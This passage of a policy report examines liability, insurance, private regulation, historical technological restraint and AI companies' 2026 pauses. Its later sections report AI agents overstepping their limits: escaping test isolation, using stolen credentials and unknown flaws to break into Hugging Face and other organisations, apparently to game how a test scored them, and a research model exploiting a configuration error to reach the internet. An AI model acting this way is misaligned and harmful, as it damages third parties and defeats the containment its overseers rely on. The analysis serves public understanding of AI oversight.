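Current American law is far from allowing any of this. As *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains, victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The $45 billion in the example would be 450 times the damage. By February 2026 Weil's proposal combined punitive damages with strict liability and a duty to carry more insurance as models become more dangerous, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave there.

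### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. But accidents cost insurers money, so insurers may inspect customers, charge riskier ones more, refuse to cover dangerous practices or pay for safety research. Trout examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in his conclusions, though he reports that it didn't fund the research.

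He finds that insurers do the most good where the other incentives are weakest, usually with rare catastrophes that hurt people outside the transaction. They do more to prevent harm when they sell a few large policies than when they sell thousands of small ones. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their customers own, tend to do best. Competition can weaken insurers' efforts, because once an insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. Clear, strict liability helps, because under negligence rules an insurer can save money by helping its customers win in court instead of preventing harm.

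Nuclear power meets most of these conditions. In the early years, American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond it. Insurers formed a joint body, now American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

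Part of that gap may reflect ordinary commercial caution, since premiums must also cover profit and uncertainty. The government also inspects and licenses reactors, so it is hard to tell how much safer the insurers made them. Insurers also had decades to study a few types of reactor that changed slowly.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if governments intervene. Under the option he sets out, the few leading developers would each have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and they couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but they probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore have to encourage AI companies to form a mutual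 insurer, or force existing insurers to share the risk as they do for nuclear power.

The price of insurance alone would hardly change a large company's behaviour. Even at a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, while Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The insurer wouldn't gain much from extra safety either. If a precaution cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, an insurer with $2 billion at stake would save an average of $10 million a year. Most of the benefit would have to come from the conditions the insurer set, such as inspections, which a company couldn't easily refuse if it needed the policy to operate. But if the AI companies owned the insurer as a mutual, they would be setting those conditions for themselves and for any newcomer that had to join.

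### What insurers cover and exclude

By late 2025, insurers were covering many of the small losses that AI causes, often without meaning to. Ordinary policies for professional errors, injuries and cyberattacks might pay out if a chatbot gave a customer false information or an AI agent wrote faulty code. Few of these policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. As losses grew, more insurers began explicitly excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies.

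Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. Trout says policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they also cap the payment for any one claim. A company could therefore be insured against its chatbot's mistakes but not against the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

Insurers might also misjudge the dangers. Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cite the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to tell a safer AI company from a more dangerous one. Trout accepts this but replies that insurers can require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with extra login checks, and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Insurers have done worst with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001 they typically covered terrorism at no extra charge,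 and afterwards Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure losses too large for any private insurer and charge AI companies according to their risk. In the earlier example, the yearly fee for the uncovered $900 billion would be $9 billion, or $4.5 billion if the company took the precaution, so the company would have a reason to take care even if no warning accident ever happened. To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including the companies' own, and pay them by a formula that rewards honest answers. But AI experts disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that the fee could easily be ten times too high or too low.

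### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. Governments would set the results they want, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of overseeing AI. Governments would need to judge only whether each regulator was getting results, and could withdraw the licences of those that weren't.

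Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version that April in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Like the early version of California's SB 813, it would give companies certified by private bodies some protection from lawsuits, in this case over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball's plan is less coercive than Hadfield and Clark's, but it encourages certification by removing some of the liability that Weil wants to strengthen. Amodei opposes that exchange. He wrote in November that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability, and also that liability alone wouldn't make AI safe.

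Under both plans, as under SB 813, private overseers may be lenient to win clients. American regulators relied on ratings from credit-rating agencies that were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 licensed private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

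The pressure could be greater in AI because regulators would have so few clients. A regulator with two AI companies as clients might lose half its income by failing one of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by checking their results, which works well for frequent harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice but badly for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator allowed a 1% yearly risk of disaster and a strict one allowed 0.5%, the chance of a clean record after ten years would be about 90% for the lenient one and 95% for the strict one. Officials could instead assign regulators to companies at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors, but that would remove the choice of regulator that makes the system a market.

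### The pull of revenue and capital spending

AI companies already have market incentives to move quickly, but most market incentives for safety don't exist yet, because liability rules, insurance mandates and licences all need legislation or favourable court decisions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 47% higher than in the second and about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. If a six-week delay held back all of that growth by six weeks, the company's revenue in a quarter like the third would be about 16% lower, a loss of nearly $3 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, since older models would keep selling and the company would save some costs. But if even a third of that $3 billion were lost profit, that would exceed the $0.5 billion the company stood to save by taking care under liability rules in the judgment-proof example.

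The share price adds to the pressure. Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation was about 40 times its revenue for the previous 12 months, so investors were paying mostly for growth that hadn't happened yet. Trout expects managers of fast-growing AI companies to worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster, because they could lose their investors within months if they fell behind.

Companies also commit to spending long before they know what they will earn. Exame's *Setor de IA assumiu dívidas de US$ 100 bi* (2025) reports that by December 2025 deals linked to OpenAI had reached $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that its partners had borrowed $100 billion to help pay for them. At a conference that month, Amodei said a company must decide years ahead how much computing power to buy. If it buys too little, it can't serve its customers, and if it buys too much, it could go bankrupt.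 He accused unnamed competitors of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. He added that chips lose value as better ones appear. A company that slows down must therefore keep paying for data centres while its equipment loses value, and one that has borrowed heavily can't afford to do so for long.

Investors could still slow AI down by withholding money for the next round of data centres, but they would probably do so because returns had disappointed them, regardless of how dangerous the models were at the time. A company that suddenly ran short of money might also cut safety research before cutting products that bring in revenue.

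## Whether societies have steered powerful technologies before

Resignations, boycotts, laws and insurance can steer AI only if people can change the course of a technology that could bring somebody a great deal of money or power. Some people have slowed such a technology or gone without it, and others have moved research from one path to another.

### Nuclear power

In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for technologies that people held back from pursuing despite a strong incentive. Nuclear power is the report's case with the most evidence, because countries with access to much the same reactors made very different choices.

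France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last in 2023. Nobody banned nuclear power in the United States, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American utilities began no reactor between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished.

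This restraint was expensive. Closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, according to research that Heninger cites. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion. For the United States, he estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of its electricity would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. The American figures are less reliable than the German ones because he assumes that different rules would bring American building costs down to South Korea's, which are about a quarter as high.

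Nuclear regulation also changed the technology. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that when construction slowed, engineers lost the chance to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the push to power AI is now undermining nuclear regulation.

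### Geoengineering

According to AI Impacts, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefits could reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Scientists long avoided even writing about it, and published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, took the idea seriously in a published article. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year.

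Between 2010 and early 2023, scientists planned two outdoor experiments to study this kind of spraying, one of them Harvard's SCoPEx, but carried out neither. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made it hard to fund, and small environmental groups campaigned against each experiment. Because nobody had tested the method, governments were unwilling to use it.

The temptation was smaller than the trillions suggest, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Heninger puts the net gain for a large country acting alone at around $10 billion a year. For Korzekwa, uncertainty about who would gain is the main reason to doubt that any of the AI Impacts cases shows strong resistance to temptation. The worst effects of warming are also still to come, so governments may only have postponed the decision. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly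 present such methods as a possible emergency remedy. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico without waiting for permission, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. A few balloons can't cool the planet, but the release shows that scientists' disapproval doesn't bind an entrepreneur who isn't a scientist.

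### Human challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. In the United States, committees called institutional review boards must approve such research. A board can expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so it has good reason to be cautious. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, and Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by finishing two months sooner. Yet the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

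In AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023), Heninger estimates that getting vaccines two months earlier would have saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. He gets these figures by spreading the pandemic's costs evenly over 25 months. Comparing deaths before and after vaccination began gives an estimate of only about 20,000 lives saved.

Even the two-month estimate is doubtful. It depends on researchers finishing their preparations by July 2020, but Heninger also reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and about eight at best. Eight months of preparation from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, would have ended in September. A two-month trial would then have finished in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. Some experts quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally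 Infecting People with Covid-19* think those trials, which enrolled 30,000 to 40,000 people for each vaccine, made challenge trials unnecessary. The review boards may therefore have given up much less than Heninger's estimate suggests. Researchers still start about 30 challenge trials a year, according to PharmaVoice.

### Nuclear weapons, cloning and encryption

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they offer a military advantage that no other weapon can match. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Governments have started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Many countries that could build a bomb, such as Japan and Germany, have not.

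Several things held back states that might have built nuclear weapons, including treaty inspections and public opposition. The United States also protected its allies, which partly substituted for weapons of their own, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. But the strongest powers all built the bomb. Governments have limited how many states have nuclear weapons, but they didn't prevent the technology from existing.

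The nuclear powers also declined to build some weapons. Maas lists radiological "death dust" and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. These were easier to give up because a state with hydrogen bombs would have gained little from them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly kept developing them in laboratories that outsiders couldn't inspect.

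No one has shown that they have cloned a person, although researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by early 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, and the risk to the child deters most doctors. But Barnett and colleagues argue that the benefits would come so slowly that a single generation of restraint is weak evidence that societies can hold back a powerful technology. A country that forbids cloning gives up almost no advantage to one that allows it.

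Controls on encryption failed. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition that companies needed a licence to export. In 1993 it also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials with legal authority decode private calls. Barnett and colleagues write that both efforts collapsed within five years, but only the Clipper Chip did. The government kept strict export limits until 2000, and for most of that time American companies sold weaker web browsers abroad. The controls could not stop strong encryption software from spreading. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and people soon copied it around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him.

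AI models are also software, so once a company releases a model for anyone to download, a government has little more chance of recalling it than it had of recalling PGP. The chips used to train models are easier to control because nobody can copy them over the internet.

### Moving research to another path

People can also steer a technology by making an alternative more attractive. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) explains how this might work. In its model, an economy uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power, and scientists work on whichever will earn them more.

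Three forces affect their choice. An invention sells more copies in the larger sector, which the economists call the market size effect. A price effect works the other way, because the less advanced sector's output is scarcer and sells for more. Scientists also build on earlier inventions, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in the more advanced sector. If the two inputs are good substitutes, buyers turn to the cheaper one, and the forces favouring the leader win. Roughly,

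reward for clean research / reward for dirty research = (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology and α is the weight of machines in production. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how strongly buyers switch when relative prices change. When ε is above 1, the more advanced technology attracts the research and pulls further ahead.

Suppose α is one third, ε is 3 and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so scientists avoid it and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplied the rewards of clean research by more than 2.5 would draw them to it. If they then improved clean technology by 2% a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up after 35 years. The government could then end the subsidy, because clean research would be at least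 as profitable without it. If the government waited ten years while dirty technology improved by 2% a year, it would have to pay the subsidy for 45 years instead of 35, and the subsidy would at first have to more than triple the rewards.

Redirecting research doesn't always get rid of the dirty input. With α at one third, a temporary policy is enough only if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, with ε at least 1.5. Below that, a growing economy keeps buying more of the dirty input even when all the scientists work on the clean one, so the government has to keep intervening. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with research subsidies, which change what people invent. They cite evidence that inventors respond to prices, such as air conditioners becoming more energy-efficient after oil prices rose in the 1970s, when earlier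 improvements had mainly made them cheaper.

### The fall in solar prices

Solar power is the best-known case of successfully redirecting a technology. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that the cost of a solar module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Bistline notes in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* that by 2017 new contracts were already cheaper than optimistic experts had forecast.

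Governments paid for much of the early market for solar panels. Germany's feed-in tariff guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a price above the retail rate under long-term contracts. Germany raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, and its renewables market soon quadrupled, according to MacroPolo (2021). Other countries, including Italy, adopted similar tariffs. *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (Morris, 2016) quotes Hal Harvey, an American energy expert, as saying the Germans "were buying a price decline". Chinese manufacturers later made panels even cheaper. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Larger factories account for 36% of the fall in cost after 2001.

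Kavlak and colleagues at MIT attribute about 60% of the whole decline in the cost of solar modules to policies that enlarged the market. Their data don't separate private research from public research, so the 60% figure assumes that companies did half of it. Taken literally, the figure means that modules would have cost about $18 per watt in 2012 without those policies. But dividing up the causes of a decline doesn't show what would have happened without one of them, since companies might have found other customers or governments might have paid for more research.

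The timing also suggests a smaller effect for the German tariff. Costs fell by about 9% a year between 1980 and 2001 and by about 11% a year over the next 11 years, so they were already falling quickly before Germany's market took off. Without that market, the decline might have slowed, because gains in panel efficiency were contributing less to it than before. The policies probably brought cheap solar power forward by years, but it is hard to say how many.

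Solar power also shows the limits of redirection. The world burned a record amount of coal in 2024, partly because demand for electricity kept growing and solar panels don't work at night. This is roughly what the model predicts when two inputs are imperfect substitutes.

### Testing the determinists' explanation

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can forgo a technology only if it has good substitutes or its advantages arrive slowly. Drago objects that they judge this after the fact, and points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until people deliberately created one. Steering can therefore produce substitutes, so people may later be able to do without a technology that has no substitute today.

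One way to test the two positions is to score each technology from 0 to 2 on four conditions, with 2 the most favourable to restraint. Barnett and colleagues rely on two of these conditions, the size and speed of the advantage and the availability of substitutes. The other two in the table are how easily outsiders can see the activity and how few actors can carry it out. The scores are rough judgements.

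| Technology | Small or slow advantage | Good substitutes | Easy to see | Few actors | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Some countries stopped building it |
| Human challenge trials | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Rare |
| Geoengineering | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | No large-scale use |
| Human cloning | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | No confirmed case |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Nine states have them |
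| Strong encryption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Spread worldwide |
| Frontier AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Undecided |

The advantage and substitutes conditions alone separate the four technologies that people mostly held back from the two that they didn't, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But nuclear weapons and encryption score the same on both conditions, even though most states still have no nuclear weapons and almost everyone with a phone uses strong encryption. Visibility and the number of actors help explain this difference, because inspectors can watch a uranium plant but nobody can find every copy of a program.

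Six cases can't prove much, and anyone who scores them already knows how they turned out, so Drago's complaint applies to the table too. The totals also give the four conditions equal weight, though some may matter more than others.

### Technologies that people forget

People's memories of abandoned technologies are also biased. Maas argues that people easily remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget technologies that nobody built. Later observers then tend to assume that these technologies were never promising, and that governments would have raced to build them if they had been.

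Restraint was one reason nuclear power stayed expensive, so someone who looks only at what a reactor costs today might wrongly conclude that it simply lost to cheaper fuels. Forecasts from the time help to correct this mistake. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, but the actual share was about 20%. However, the commission had a reason to promote nuclear power, so its forecast may have been too optimistic.

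The case studies are biased in the opposite direction, because Heninger and Maas both looked for technologies that people had held back from. Their lists prove that restraint is possible, but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds. Maas's list also mixes deliberate steering with other kinds of case. For example, English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

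### Where AI falls

Frontier AI has the same total as nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. The companies' data centres are easy to find, but Korzekwa points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether one is training an AI model or updating a search engine. Frontier AI offers a large advantage, and offers it quickly. Maas adds that past projects were easier to abandon when they were slow and earned nothing along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each new model.

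Pacing would score better than giving up frontier AI altogether, because companies would keep their existing models and forgo only a few months of advantage. Governments could also try to redirect research by paying for safer designs or buying only those. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument implies that such support could be temporary if safer designs became good substitutes for riskier ones. A business that wants reliable software might accept a safer design as a substitute, but an army that wants the most capable system available is less likely to.

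How much advantage leaders expect from AI also depends on how dangerous they believe it is. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody could benefit from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Leaders who were convinced of this would have much less reason to race. But they would have to be convinced before anyone built such a system, and AI experts disagree about whether it would be so dangerous.

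AI may also require more complete restraint than earlier technologies did. A country that builds half as many nuclear power plants produces about half as much waste, but Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even a policy that worked as well as the limits on nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have, could fail.

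## What has made AI companies hold back

Nearly all recorded cases of AI companies holding back date from 2026. For years before that, outsiders had asked them to pause, and several companies had promised to do so under certain conditions. Neither the requests nor the promises appear to have stopped any training run.

### The 2023 letter and the pledges to pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked every AI company in an open letter to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company agreed to pause, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a pause might have disrupted its plans very little. But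 companies had no assurance from the letter that their rivals would stop too, and no reason to fear ignoring it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because companies couldn't have used the time well. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so looking for dangerous behaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful now that models show the faults researchers need to study. This is a fair point about technical research, but the letter proposing the pause also called on companies and governments to use the six months to agree on safety rules and set up independent oversight. Neither required better models, and Amodei is asking for both today.

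Several companies then made conditional promises. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed it to pausing if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits each company would set for itself.

The companies could rewrite these promises, and some did. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards in detail before it trained a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 without having defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival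 released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. TBPN Digest (2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. It had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another, but METR later found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR thought they were mainly trying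 to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

Other companies then disclosed similar break-ins. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Those break-ins happened in May, two months before the one at Hugging Face, and nothing visibly changed while the public was unaware of them, so an incident evidently does little by itself to make companies hold back.

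### The restraints of 2026

A government order compelled Anthropic to act on 12 June. No law specifically required any of the other restraints in the table.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What came just before | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public | Anthropic finds that Mythos is very good at getting past cyber defences | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
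| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A US government order | Use of its two best models |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run | The break-in at Hugging Face | A quarter of production engineering projects paused |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some training for several weeks | Its own models' break-ins | About 150 product engineers moved, new features delayed |
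| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and promises to admit embedded evaluators; OpenAI follows | Faster AI research, more break-ins, Jacob Coxon's resignation | No delay to any model |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reaches the internet | Not published |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raise safety concerns | Sales of one model |
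| November–January | Anthropic delays pretraining and holds back new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, more than 100 staff moved |

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic held back Mythos months before the break-in at Hugging Face. It announced the model in April but kept it from the public, partly because it considered Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). It released a version on 9 June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February, the month in which it removed its pledge to pause, so the pledge was probably not the reason. The public didn't know the model existed until April, so it couldn't have asked for the delay. The delay is the best evidence that people inside an AI company will give something up on their own judgement, although Anthropic would also have faced lawsuits and political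 trouble if criminals had used Mythos in a serious attack.

The June order is the clearest case of a government stopping a release. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, officials banned all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using it or Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. The government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's protections. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had shared findings with the company, and that its chief executive discussed the issue with officials. Agencies within the department that issued the order had approved Fable for launch just days before.

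The order took effect far sooner than any new law could have. But officials approved a model and then froze it within a week, so they don't seem to have had a settled way of judging it. The order restricted who could use the two models but left Anthropic free to train stronger ones.

### Pauses to repair a fault

OpenAI's August pause followed directly from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic responded similarly to break-ins by its own AI, and stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and they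 had to meet set criteria before they returned to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a later statement in which OpenAI said the pause had come at a "real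 competitive cost" but gave no figure.

Each of these pauses began with a specific fault and ended when the company judged that it had done enough to fix it. Almost any software company would stop a system that was breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. So the pauses are weak evidence that a company would slow down for a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of that, because the company acted on its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour before the public had used the model. Two months of public break-ins may have made the company more willing to listen to them.

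### Slowing down without a fault to fix

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

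Other events may have influenced when Anthropic's CEO published his essay. Coxon had resigned that week, and Anthropic had disclosed another break-in the week before, as Shah notes in *Le directeur général d'Anthropic exhorte les entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA à ralentir*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the essay shares Coxon's diagnosis without naming him, but commits Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators. The other steps depended on other companies and governments. For example, rivals would need a US antitrust exemption before they could discuss some ways of limiting their pace. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman also promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments.

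Anthropic later slowed down without waiting for its rivals. For its next model, it postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also held back new frontier models from general release and delayed full internal use of one of them, according to Boursorama's *Le directeur général d'Anthropic, Amodei, présente un plan*.

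The delay to internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans in August to release a model it called "Model 2", but was already using it heavily for coding and generating data.

The cause of the pretraining delay is harder to establish. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month. It said this was to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If this was the same delay, Anthropic chose it before METR published its review, though METR had been working inside the company since August. Any company has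 a commercial reason to guard its most valuable asset, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic also moved staff to alignment and monitoring, so concern about safety probably contributed.

### What the incidents changed

No company is known to have paused training over safety in the 40 months between the 2023 letter and Hugging Face's disclosure. Within ten weeks of the disclosure, OpenAI had paused twice and Anthropic once. Campaigners, scientists and worried employees had been pressing the companies throughout, so the break-ins were almost certainly the deciding factor in these three pauses. They explain less about Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos and about the pretraining delay. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was the speed of AI research, which would have been a reason even without the break-ins.

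But the incidents had their effect through people who already had some leverage. Hugging Face noticed the attack and published it, METR's specialists worked out what the agents had done, and managers who could halt a training run decided to do so. Staff at several companies had also signed their joint statement on pacing a week after OpenAI's disclosure. This is encouraging evidence for individuals and experts, though it comes from a period when public embarrassment had made managers unusually willing to listen.

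The evidence that regulation has held companies back is less direct. The penalties in California's SB 53 may have made OpenAI more careful about GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have cited them as a reason. Requiring companies to report incidents could also reveal break-ins more reliably than counting on victims to notice them or reporters to ask about them. Customers and insurers played no visible part in any of these decisions, and investors mainly gave companies a reason to hurry.

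### Commercial motives

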